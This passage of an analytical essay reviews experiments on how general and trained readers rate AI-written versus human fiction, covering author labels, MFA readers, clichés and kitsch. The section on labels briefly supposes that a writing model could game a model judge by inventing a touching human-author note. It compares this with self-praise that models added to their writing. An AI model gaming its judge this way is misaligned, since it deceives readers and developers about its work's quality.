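Weisberg's explanation is that AI writing tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process, which is close to Porter and Machery's explanation for the poems. Some people who compared the stories in online discussions disliked this same quality. They complained that ChatGPT's versions stated their themes almost immediately and kept restating them, while the human stories left readers to work out what mattered. These commenters knew which stories were ChatGPT's, so their judgments weren't blind either.

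Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind examined more than 50,000 AI stories and found that they "over-explain themes and favor tidy, single-track plots," according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. Human stories moved around more in time and made their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous.

So 404 Media and Weisberg seem to describe much the same trait, one as a fault and the other as a reason for the stories' appeal. Both could be right about different readers. Someone reading a single story for a paid survey may be glad to know what it is about, while someone who reads a lot of fiction may feel that the story has left them nothing to interpret.

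Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who wasn't involved in the Villanova study, gives a related explanation in Il Foglio. He thinks models learn to behave like an average, inoffensive and accommodating person who can appeal to almost anyone. Klinge and colleagues make a similar argument about training for mass appeal.

The experiment varied the author and the label, but not the clarity of the writing, so these explanations remain interpretations. A more direct test would be to have ChatGPT write two versions of each story with the same plot, one that states the theme and one that only implies it. If Weisberg is right, general readers should rate the first version higher.

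If her explanation is correct, the Villanova ratings reflect a taste for fluent prose and provide little evidence of how readers would respond to ornate prose.

### Picking out the human story

Sears and Weisberg recruited another 905 people for two more experiments. Each person read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme, then tried to identify the human one. They chose correctly about 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

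Only the 52% result is consistent with guessing, although the abstract summarizes both results as no better than chance. If each experiment had about 450 participants, guessing would produce a figure between roughly 45% and 55% in 95% of such experiments. The 39% result is well below that range. About 61% of the readers in that experiment chose ChatGPT's story as the human one, so they must have noticed some difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

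These readers, like Porter and Machery's, may have attributed the text they preferred to a person. In an Italian experiment with short stories, about as many participants got the authorship backward as got it right, which may also mean that they thought the AI texts were better written. Accuracy can depend on the particular stories or on how the researchers ask the question, which could explain the gap between 39% and 52%.

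People who said they knew more about AI were more accurate, but those who said they knew more about fiction were not. Weisberg says in Il Foglio that people with a literary background did worse. Participants described their own expertise, so the result is weak evidence about professional writers or editors.

Weisberg suggests that familiarity with AI helps people recognize its typical patterns. This would reconcile the result with the Maryland and DeepMind study, which found AI fiction easy to detect. The patterns become obvious over thousands of stories, but someone reading one pair has to know what to look for. As more readers learn them, tests without labels will become less blind because more readers will recognize the AI stories.

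### The same text with a different label

The largest set of label experiments, run at the University of Michigan, consists of 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. In the first five, the researchers asked participants to rate ChatGPT's poems and short stories for quality, creativity and enjoyment, and varied what they told them about the author.

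The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that people rated a text 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI had written all or part of it. The drop persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. Since the texts were identical, the writing can't explain the difference.

That penalty is about as large as the 6% lead in quality that ChatGPT's stories had in the Villanova experiment, and about twice the label effect there. The studies used different texts and rating scales, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, an accurate label might remove the AI advantage or, judging by the Villanova figures, halve it.

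A lower rating could reflect either a bias in how people judge the writing or a real wish to read work by people. An experiment by Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals at Princeton University helps separate these two explanations. They based it on *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. According to Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), 556 people and a panel of language models saw an original text and an AI attempt at the same style, then chose the one that captured the style better. Martin and Haverals swapped some of the author labels.

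The answers changed with the labels, even though whether a passage sounds like an official letter, for example, depends only on its words. Wanting fiction to come from a person gives a reader no reason to think a passage sounds more like an official letter when it's labeled as human-written. In this task, at least, the label seems to have distorted people's judgment of the text.

The language models showed the same bias, so a model judge may give a story a lower score just because it is labeled as AI-written. Most judges in training see only the text, which avoids the problem unless the text contains its own label. The Princeton experiment didn't test it, but a writing model could conceivably raise its score by adding a touching note from an invented human author. Such a note would resemble the self-praise that Jia and colleagues' writing models added to their work.

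### Ratings compared with time and money

People may also say they think less of an AI story but read it just as eagerly. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this with 654 participants, who assessed a short story labeled as either human-written or AI-generated. The participants also reported how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. The experiment was incentivized, so their answers had consequences for them.

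Readers rated the story significantly lower when it had the AI label. However, with either label, they spent about the same amount of time reading it and were willing to pay and work about as much to reach the end.

This suggests that ratings exaggerate how much readers mind AI authorship. Readers can give a low rating for free to express disapproval of AI in general, but if they pay less, they may miss the ending. However, with about 327 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. People also sometimes want to know how a mediocre story ends, so paying to finish one may show curiosity about the plot more than enjoyment of the writing.

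The participants had also already started the story when they made their decision. In a bookshop, an AI label could put people off before they start reading. Marketplace notes that authors accused of using AI have lost publishing deals or had books pulled from sale. Publishers and booksellers may have acted out of legal worries or fear of bad publicity, so this isn't direct evidence of what readers would buy.

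Abel and Johnson compared author labels rather than human and AI writing, so their results don't show that people would pay more for ChatGPT's stories than for human ones. The results do indicate that disclosing AI authorship may do little to reduce how much people read once they have started. Sears and Weisberg found higher ratings for ChatGPT's stories but didn't measure spending. An experiment that combined the two designs could show whether people still prefer AI stories when the stories are accurately labeled and cost money.

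### Whether a preference counts if a label weakens it

If readers enjoy a story less once they learn that AI wrote it, a developer has to decide whether a model judge should predict their rating before or after they find out. Il Foglio considers the label effect a prejudice because people wrongly value a story more for the life and hard work behind it. On that view, the sound rating is the one readers give without knowing the author. The Princeton results support this for questions about the text alone, such as how well it captures a style.

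Enjoyment is different because readers can reasonably care about things outside the text. A memoir of an illness, for example, loses something if nobody was ill. Weisberg links the preference for stories labeled as human-written to a desire for authenticity. He has also argued that people write partly to express themselves and make sense of their lives, which gives writing a value beyond the finished product. Luke Kennard, who teaches creative writing at the University of Birmingham, objects that AI companies built their models on stolen texts and that their data centers do serious harm. Someone who agrees with Kennard could enjoy a story, learn where it came from and sincerely wish they had read something else, without having misjudged the prose.

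This matters most when choosing between AI fiction and human fiction. Suppose readers give an AI story 7 out of 10 and a human story 6.8 when neither is labeled. If they rate the AI story half a point lower when they know AI wrote it, the human story comes out ahead. A publisher who relied on the unlabeled ratings would have chosen the story that readers like less when they know who wrote each one.

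The label effect matters less for training, where a judge usually compares several stories by the same model. If two AI stories score 7 and 6 without labels, and the AI label lowers each score by half a point, they score 6.5 and 5.5. The order stays the same, so a judge that picks the first story still matches the preference of readers who know that AI wrote both. The label effect therefore gives little reason to think that a judge is rewarding the wrong AI stories, unless the penalty varies with the writing. Readers might, for example, mind AI authorship more in a confession of grief than in a detective puzzle.

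The penalty varies between readers. In the Villanova experiment, people with more positive views of AI gave higher ratings to stories labeled as AI-written, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The Michigan researchers have also asked whether the penalty will last. A developer who measured how informed readers react would have to keep measuring as attitudes changed.

Measuring only the reactions of misinformed readers would be worse. The highest ratings in the Villanova experiment came from people who wrongly believed that a person had written ChatGPT's story. A company could raise its ratings by hiding who wrote its fiction, without improving the writing. If the target is what readers enjoy when they know the author, that would be reward hacking, even with no model judge involved.

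## Trained writers and general readers choosing between the same passages

Sears and Weisberg studied only general readers. Ismayilzada and colleagues used two experts, both psychology students, and human stories written by amateurs. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used better-qualified readers and stronger human writing. They released the paper in October 2025 and revised it after recruiting many more general readers.

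### One assignment for writers and models

Nearly all of the 28 human writers were students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage whose content they had to recreate. Three writers imitated each author. They were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit.

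GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. These 2024 models are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how current models would do. Their output counts as default AI prose because it came from a prompt alone, although few users would supply 20 samples of an author's work.

The 28 writers then served as the trained readers but did not judge their own passages. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific. In each blind comparison, a reader saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content. In some comparisons, readers chose which was better written. In others, they also saw the author's original and chose which passage came closer to its style. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 choices.

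For the quality question, readers were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency defined as "natural and smooth writing." That wording favors fluent prose. The question also didn't cover which passage readers enjoyed more.

### From odds ratios to win rates

The paper's main results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread here because the analysis enters each choice twice, once for the AI passage and once for the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the human passage's odds are (1 − p) / p. The odds ratio (OR) divides one by the other:

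OR = (p / (1 − p))²

Solving for p gives the win rate:

p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

An odds ratio of 1 means an even split. The square root of an odds ratio of 1.87 is about 1.37, which gives a win rate of 1.37 / 2.37, or 58%, the same as the paper reports. Treating 1.87 as ordinary odds would incorrectly give 65%.

These are the results for writing quality, including those for a second set of AI passages, which came from models with further training on an author's books (fine-tuning):

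| AI prose | Readers | Odds ratio | AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Trained | 0.13 | 27% (calculated here) |
| Default | General | 1.82 | 57% (calculated here) |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% |

The two calculated figures match the averages of the win rates that the paper gives for the three models separately.

Trained readers clearly preferred human writing to default AI prose, while general readers mildly favored the AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference as six- to eightfold, but that figure reflects the squared odds. When judging quality, they chose the human passages about 2.7 times as often as the AI ones.

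The gap between trained and general readers also varied widely by model. Trained readers chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's passages only 19% of the time, but chose Claude's 43% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval (33% to 54%) that includes an even split. General readers chose GPT-4o's passages 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. The two groups were 43 percentage points apart on GPT-4o but only 16 apart on Claude.

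The general readers' mild preference is similar to the result of a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. More than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages in the quiz, and 54% preferred the AI text. People who choose to take such a quiz aren't a random sample, but they probably include many who would never join a paid study.

No model judge rated the passages in this experiment. In an earlier benchmark by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, GPT-4o chose the AI text over the human text in more than 90% of pairs. A judge that did the same here would favor the AI text, as the general readers did, but by a much wider margin. The two groups' win rates can also be used to calculate what mix of trained writers and general readers would split evenly over default AI prose.

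### Is there a single lay taste?

Kappa for the quality of default AI prose was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Given the win rates above, two trained readers would agree on about 77% of pairs, compared with 61% by chance, and two general readers on about 55%, compared with 51% by chance.

One general reader's choice of passage barely helps predict another's, so the 57% win rate doesn't reflect a shared view of which passages are better. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this low agreement because they think general readers have diverse tastes. Hasty or arbitrary choices would also lower kappa, although the researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison and screened the written reasons for signs of random answers. Showing the same readers some of the pairs again would help separate the two explanations, since a reader with stable tastes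 should make the same choice twice.

Low agreement among general readers limits how well any judge can predict one reader's choices. A judge that always picked the passage most general readers preferred would match an individual reader only about 63% of the time, according to a rough calculation that assumes the AI passages' popularity followed a bell curve across pairs. Its kappa with individuals would therefore be low, even though it always sided with the majority. A fairer test would compare a judge with the combined choices of many readers, which average out much of the individual variation.

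The trained readers' higher kappa means they agreed with each other more, so a developer can measure their preferences more easily, using only a few of them to get a reasonably stable verdict, but it doesn't make their taste more correct.

### After training on an author's books

For the second part of the experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought ebooks by 30 of the living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarize each passage. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's own words. They kept the original of the test passage out of the training material. The models were trained only to imitate published books, with no judge or reward.

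Each version wrote one passage, which readers compared with the same three human passages that the default AI prose had faced. A change in the human writing therefore can't explain the change in the results. The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o with and without the extra training, because neither of the other models had any:

| GPT-4o's win rate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
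| Quality, trained readers | 19% | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 62% | 70% |
| Style, trained readers | 32% | 74% |
| Style, general readers | 53% | 80% |

The "before" figures cover all 50 authors and the "after" figures only 30, so they aren't perfectly matched. But this difference is unlikely to explain a 39-point rise among trained readers.

This result suggests that a developer may not have to choose between pleasing the public and pleasing writers. Fine-tuning removed much of what trained readers disliked about GPT-4o's prose, and general readers liked the fine-tuned prose at least as much. Apparently, what attracted general readers to the default passages can also be found in other styles. A model judge that rewards the default style could therefore push a writer away from prose that both groups prefer. Readers never chose directly between GPT-4o's default and fine-tuned passages,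 so that comparison is still needed to confirm this.

The trained readers' preference after fine-tuning is less well supported than the general readers'. It rests on 270 choices involving 30 AI passages. The confidence interval, 52% to 64%, accounts for differences between readers but not for the chance that another 30 passages would have done worse. GPT-4o also corrected the AI passages' grammar, awkward wording and logical slips, and the researchers regenerated passages that copied the original or left out some of the content. The human passages apparently had no such cleanup, since one in the paper misspells "fantasizing."

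The result is more robust for general readers. Across both groups, the AI passage won more than half of the choices on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and general readers made seven eighths of those choices.

A larger sample changed one conclusion. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzed the same experiment with 131 general readers, five for each comparison, and counted majority votes instead of individual choices. It found no significant difference between the two groups after fine-tuning, which suggested that their tastes had converged. With 516 general readers, both groups favored the fine-tuned prose, but general readers clearly favored it more, by 70% to 58%.

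### Clichés and the trained readers' dislike

Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written, flagged 97% of the default AI passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In comparisons with default AI prose, trained readers chose passages with a Pangram score of 0.9 about 31% of the time, compared with 69% for those with a score of 0.1. General readers chose high-scoring passages slightly more often than low-scoring ones.

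Chakrabarty and colleagues then looked for features of the text that might explain the penalty. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in every passage and counted only the phrases that two of the researchers, working independently, both judged to be clichés. A passage's cliché density was the percentage of its words in those phrases.

Cliché density rose with the Pangram score (correlation 0.60). The researchers estimated that 16.4% of the score's effect on trained readers' choices came through clichés, or roughly 6 of the 38 percentage points between 69% and 31%. The estimate combines how closely clichés track the score with how strongly they affect choices when the score is held constant.

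This supports a stylistic cause, because the readers saw no author labels and must have been reacting to the words themselves. Clichés are a measurable part of what they disliked. For example, GPT-4o's default imitation of Han Kang describes a dying newborn as "a candle flickering in a relentless wind." The fine-tuned version has no such comparison at that point, and the mother feels that "the cold from the earthen floor invaded her back."

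Trained readers could also have recognized AI passages by their clichés and rejected them out of dislike for AI, even without a label. One of the writers later said they were good at spotting AI essays and wouldn't normally enjoy AI writing. A better test would insert the same clichés into human passages and remove them from AI ones.

The finding is also limited because clichés account for only about a sixth of the effect. Adding two other features raises the explained share to just 25.4%. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3% of the effect, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That result is weak evidence, because Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, leaving hardly any detection effect to explain.

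Cliché density also does not measure how ornate prose is. The Han Kang simile is both ornate and familiar, but "my heart raced" is a plain cliché, and Heilig's photon sentence is ornate but not a cliché. The closest proxy for ornament was the number of adjectives, which correlated only 0.10 with the Pangram score.

A measure of reading ease had a correlation of −0.23. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this to mean that AI text has simpler syntax. On the usual scale, though, a higher score means easier text, so the negative correlation would mean that the AI passages were slightly harder. In that case, general readers can't have preferred default AI prose merely for its short words and sentences. Clear organization and smooth transitions can also make a passage feel easy, but reading-ease formulas don't measure them.

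### The reasons each group gave

Readers had to explain every choice in a few sentences. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers most often praised a passage because it flowed well, was better organized or was easier to follow. They also called passages moving, powerful or beautiful, usually without saying why. One of them asked about an imitation of David Foster Wallace, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" Wallace is known for very long sentences, so the passage may have lost that reader's vote because it imitated him well.

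Trained readers wrote more than general readers, an average of 126 words compared with 79, and quoted more of the text. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives, and how particular images supported the theme. They objected to repetition, overwriting and explanations of what a scene had already made clear. Two of them called the same imitation of Annie Ernaux too expository, and one complained that it kept spelling out the class difference between the characters.

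Trained and general readers gave reasons that led them to opposite choices on a passage in the style of Tony Tulathimutte. In it, a man named Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows and feels let down when nobody minds. All three trained readers preferred a human version to GPT-4o's default version, and two of them complained about the AI's comparison with an overcooked spaghetti noodle. But trained readers preferred the fine-tuned version to the same human passage 3–0, praising the AI narrator's slangy, distinctive voice. A general reader who preferred the human version said the AI text was "hard to grasp at first."

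In both groups, some of these reasons repeated the words "coherence", "fluency" and "effectiveness" from the question. If asked about enjoyment or originality, general readers might have given different reasons and perhaps made different choices.

The emphasis on ease fits the Hedonic Fluency Model. But one of the general readers' favorites was the fine-tuned imitation of Marilynne Robinson, a dense, ornate passage in which the narrator imagines sculpting a woman from snow and adorning her with rare flowers. It includes the sentence "Her breast caved into a hollow of regret." Readers preferred the passage on quality in 66 of 72 choices. Trained readers made nine of the 72, so general readers preferred it in at least 57 of their 63. One general reader called it "coherent and very poetic."

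General readers can therefore strongly prefer ornate prose in at least some comparisons. The competing human versions may have helped, since one of them rambles about a berry through several long, loosely joined clauses. The plainer imitation of Han Kang did almost as well, with 64 of 72, so a passage could succeed with these readers with or without ornament. The Robinson passage also has a recognizable speaker, and its images keep returning to her longing for someone absent, whereas Heilig's extreme sentences give readers nothing comparable to follow.

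### When the writers learned what they had chosen

A few weeks after the comparisons, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews. Before the interview, each received a list of 15 comparisons. In ten of them, a reader had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

Many of the writers were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" and had thought they were better at recognizing AI writing. Another said, "A little upset. A little humbled, but mostly upset." One who often edits high school essays had heard that AI merely recycles clichés, and was surprised to find passages by what seemed "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny." Others began to doubt their own skill. One asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" and went back to their work to look for something no model could imitate.

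Some writers reconsidered how they had judged the passages. One admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. General readers cited readability most often, so the two groups' tastes may overlap more than their written reasons suggest. Another writer pointed out that comparing short passages without context could encourage anyone to choose the smoother one.

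Several writers responded by valuing writing for something other than the finished text. One called writing "a way of seeing or a way of thinking," which AI takes away from the person who uses it. Another said that literature should offer new understanding of the world, and a third doubted that a model trained on past work could produce anything completely new. These views may be sound, and they show what informed readers might want from literature. But the writers voiced them after learning who wrote the passages, and the views don't change which passages they had found better written.

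The interviews can't show how common such reactions would be. The lists contained only cases the AI had won, and included passages from both the default and the fine-tuned models. Seven writers didn't take part. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked the writers to mark whether they agreed with each verdict, but don't report how many did. That count would have shown whether knowing the author changed anyone's judgment of the text itself.

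### Do the trained readers share a school style?

The trained readers were aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and came from a small number of programs. Their agreement might reflect what those programs teach more than any general ability to recognize good writing. The literary scholar John Aldridge accused MFA programs of producing "clonal fabrications of writers," and some participants had similar complaints. One said that the MFA pushes students to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way" and that students arrive having read the same books. Another compared AI's uniform voice to the homogenizing effect of the programs.

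The written reasons give the objection some support. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how the programs' guiding slogan changed from "Show, don't tell" to "Find your voice." The trained readers echoed both slogans when they criticized passages that explained too much and praised distinctive narrators. One said they rejected an AI imitation of Junot Díaz because it told where the original showed.

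Such standards could also count against human writers from other traditions. In *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, Ghosal (2026) sees cultural bias in how people conflate AI writing with features of postcolonial melodrama. Melodrama typically states strong feelings openly, and trained readers in this experiment marked passages down for sentimentality and overwrought language. A writer in that tradition might lose to an MFA student for much the same reasons GPT-4o did. A judge trained on these readers' choices would learn their preference for restraint along with their dislike of clichés.

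Loyalty to the programs can't fully explain the trained readers' choices, because they preferred passages from the fine-tuned model to those of their fellow writers. Fine-tuning may have brought GPT-4o closer to the style the programs teach, since at least nine of the 30 authors, including George Saunders, Jhumpa Lahiri and Díaz, attended American writing programs. But the other authors include Rushdie, Han Kang and Orhan Pamuk, so the training material was far from uniform. Comparing the trained readers' choices for the two groups of authors would test whether the programs' style explains the preference, though with only nine choices per author the answer would be rough.

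The objection also applies to the human passages, since the same writers produced them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good at imitating others and that payment may not bring out their best work. One participant said they had treated the task partly as paid labor, with limited time. Weak human passages would have raised the AI's win rate with both groups, before and after fine-tuning. That wouldn't explain why the trained readers' verdict reversed, but a 58% win rate over these imitations doesn't show that the AI would beat the same writers' original fiction, let alone the authors they were imitating.

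Readers with a different literary education could settle much of this by judging the same pairs. If editors in Lagos, Delhi and London also preferred the fine-tuned passages to the default ones, the shared habits of American writing programs would be unlikely to explain the preference.

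## Readers who called a story kitsch and still preferred it

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, general readers mildly favored passages that trained readers rejected. A similar conflict can occur within one person. Klinge and colleagues asked each reader which of two stories was kitschier and which they enjoyed more.

### What makes a work kitsch

Painters and art dealers in Munich began using the word "kitsch" around 1870 for cheap art. People now apply it to garden gnomes, soap operas and sentimental songs. Klinge and colleagues take three criteria for kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka's 1996 book *Kitsch and Art*.

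Kulka's first criterion for kitsch is that it evokes stock emotions, which nearly everyone shares, such as love, grief or nostalgia. Most of its effect comes from its subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, pleases someone who was happy in Paris but means little to anyone else.

Kitsch is also competently made but conventional, because its audience must recognize the subject at once. A toddler's copy of the Mona Lisa is too unskilled to be kitsch, and a cubist painting would have been too unconventional in 1900.

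Kitsch has little artistic value. It may be beautiful, but it adds almost nothing to what its audience already thinks and feels about its subject.

Klinge and colleagues' main example is a GPT-3.5 imitation of Byron from Porter and Machery's collection. Its neat quatrains describe a beautiful woman with eyes "that shine like stars above" who hides a broken heart. By contrast, the far-fetched sentences that GPT models praised in Heilig's tests fail the second criterion, because nobody could recognize their subject at once. So a popular taste for kitsch wouldn't explain why anyone would like them.

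### Ten prize winners and ten stories by GPT-4o

The human stories were ten winning entries from an online flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. Klinge and colleagues chose them to cover what they judged to be a range of kitschiness. GPT-4o summarized each story's premise in fewer than 20 words, then wrote a new story from the summary without seeing the original.

In one of the winning stories, Tom drinks on a park bench and remembers drunkenly screaming Bella's name in a playground while other parents gathered up their children. In GPT-4o's version, Sam sits in a dark room with a whiskey bottle and a stuffed lion that belonged to his dead daughter. The narrator explains the accident and Sam's guilt, and the story ends with Sam hoping to honor her memory by changing.

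Some of that sentimentality may come from the method. The summary for this pair began "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair" and left out the bench and the playground. A person working only from that sentence might also have written a tearjerker. Commissioning human stories from the same summaries would show how much of the difference is due to GPT-4o.

In a pilot study, 60 people recruited online said which story in each pair was kitschier and explained what they meant by the word. They picked the AI story 50.7% of the time overall, but the rate varied with their definitions, which fell into four main groups. People who associated kitsch with strong emotion picked the AI story 68.2% of the time, while those who thought it meant bad art picked it 31.0% of the time.

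In the main study, 101 people first chose one of the four definitions and then applied it to five pairs of stories. They were also asked to "disregard kitsch for a moment" and say which story in each pair they had enjoyed more. Nobody told them where the stories came from.

They enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of their 505 choices (95% confidence interval 62.6% to 71.0%). The AI story led in all four groups, with 60% to 72% of the choices. That is a substantial lead over prize-winning stories, though ten pairs are a small sample of human and AI fiction.

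The groups differed much more on which story was kitschier, and on how that judgment related to enjoyment:

| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | Called the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more when the human story was kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more when the AI story was kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to read | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
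| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The emotional and easy-to-read definitions correspond to Kulka's first two criteria. Readers who chose either one usually called the AI story kitschier, so they noticed the traits that Klinge and colleagues attribute to AI fiction. Readers who defined kitsch as bad art more often applied the word to the human story.

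### Enjoying a story and judging it

The last two columns show an interaction, meaning that the link between calling the AI story kitschier and enjoying it depends on how the reader defines kitsch. In the easy-to-read group, enjoyment of the AI story was 28 percentage points higher when readers judged it the kitschier one, but in the bad-art group it was 62 points lower.

The 28-point rise is less certain than it looks. The published percentages match readers in this group preferring the AI story in 48 of the 60 pairs where they called it kitschier, and in 13 of the other 25. Even if every choice were independent, the true rise could be anywhere from about 6 to 50 points. The survey's wording may also have produced some of the rise, because the full definition described kitsch as "skillfully written and pleasant to read," which overlaps with the question about enjoyment.

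The bad-art group has the same problem in reverse, because its definition mentioned stories that are boring or no fun to read. These readers' enjoyment mostly matched their judgment. They called the human story kitschier in 75 of their 110 choices and enjoyed the AI story more in 68 of those 75. They seem to have found the AI stories better as well as more enjoyable, even though the human stories had won prizes.

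Readers can notice that a story relies on familiar emotional appeals, which many critics would count against it, and still prefer to read it. The clearest evidence comes from readers who defined kitsch by emotion, as a story that can feel "sentimental, manipulative, or on the nose." They called the AI story kitschier in 149 of 175 choices, and in 95 of those 149 they still enjoyed it more.

This doesn't show that people enjoyed stories they considered artistically worse. The emotional definition also included the fun of sharing familiar feelings, so some readers may have meant "kitschier" as praise. Klinge and colleagues didn't ask which story had more artistic value, the subject of Kulka's third criterion. Adding that question would make it possible to count how often people enjoy the story they think has less artistic value.

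The wording of a question therefore matters when researchers compare a model judge with people. If a developer asks the judge to score originality or depth, readers' enjoyment can't confirm its scores, and a low score for originality doesn't show that the judge was wrong about what people enjoy.

### Why ease might be enjoyable

Klinge and colleagues explain the appeal of kitsch partly through the Hedonic Fluency Model, which Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman proposed in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004). According to the model, people tend to like things that they can take in easily, a quality called processing fluency. Symmetry, strong contrast with the background, resemblance to a typical example and repetition all make an object easier to process. That ease feels pleasant, and people respond as if the pleasure came from the object.

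If this theory is right, people should enjoy a conventional story more than an inventive one, but the experiments that Klinge and colleagues cite mostly used pictures and symbols. A story can be easy in some ways and hard in others, such as when it has simple sentences but an ambiguous ending. The kitsch study didn't measure how easily people read the stories. Timing readers or testing their comprehension would show whether they enjoyed the easier stories more.

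Ease also can't fully explain what people like. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) cites research in which people liked things that were hard to process. To account for both tastes, Ortlieb, who co-wrote the kitsch study, and Claus-Christian Carbon propose that people want familiar, easy works when they feel vulnerable and more challenging ones when they feel secure. If so, a reader surveyed once might choose differently on another day, in a different mood.

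### Is kitsch unavoidable?

Klinge and colleagues call kitsch "an almost necessary consequence" of how companies train language models, and find it hard to imagine a training method that would prevent it. They give three reasons. Models learn to predict the next word, which favors familiar phrases and common emotional themes. Training on human ratings then reinforces whatever pleases the most people. And a model has no inner life, so it has no artistic intention to express.

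Which words are probable depends on the text a model learns from, so the argument from prediction is too broad. In Han Kang's novels, the probable next word is the one Han Kang would write. GPT-4o was still learning by prediction when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned it on individual authors' books. Trained readers had rejected its default prose, but they narrowly preferred its fine-tuned prose to that of MFA writers.

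That reversal is still compatible with Klinge and colleagues' view. The fine-tuned models worked from summaries of real passages, so a human author had supplied the situation and much of its emotional complexity. Fine-tuning may have removed GPT-4o's conventional style without giving it anything of its own to write about. Kulka also considers kitsch parasitic on styles that other artists invented, and by that standard even an excellent imitation of Han Kang could be kitsch. The kitsch study included no fine-tuned models. Showing its readers the default and fine-tuned passages would reveal whether they still consider the fine-tuned ones kitsch.

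The argument about human ratings has better support, but it also suggests that developers have a choice. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier work that traced models' loss of variety to training on people's preferences. Training on example texts preserved variety, while training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses reduced it. Afterward, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, repeated answers to the same question all meant the same thing. TruthfulQA asks factual questions, where repeating the right answer is desirable, so those percentages may not carry over to fiction.

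One likely cause is typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar responses. A developer could counter it by rewarding variety as well as popularity, or by fine-tuning on books. Raising the temperature is unlikely to help, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that this increases incoherence more reliably than novelty.

The argument from intention concerns where a text came from, so no experiment with readers could refute it. If writing without artistic intention is always kitsch, every story a model writes on its own is kitsch, however much trained readers admire it. That may be a reasonable philosophical position, but it can't be used to predict which stories people will enjoy.

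### Does the liking last?

Klinge and colleagues suspect that AI prose can't reward sustained engagement, but their readers saw each story only once. Under the Hedonic Fluency Model, people should instead like a story more each time they read it, because repetition makes it easier to process.

People tend to prefer things they have seen before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In a 2003 study, James Cutting briefly showed students Impressionist paintings, showing lesser-known ones four times as often as famous ones. Afterward, these students preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who hadn't seen the images. Cutting concluded that exposure strongly influences which paintings become classics.

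All of Cutting's paintings were by respected artists. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that added an artist whom critics despise. One reviewer had called the work of Thomas Kinkade, the American "Painter of Light," "a kitsch crime against aesthetics." The researchers compared Kinkade's paintings with little-known ones by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais that were roughly similar in subject and color.

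Over seven weeks of classes, 57 students saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times. They then rated 60 images on a ten-point scale, as did a control group that hadn't seen them before. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it.

Accounts of the Millais ratings differ. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), a press release about the study, the ratings didn't change significantly. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* report that students liked the paintings more after seeing them repeatedly. An increase too small to be statistically significant would fit all three accounts. Either way, repetition helped Kinkade less than Millais.

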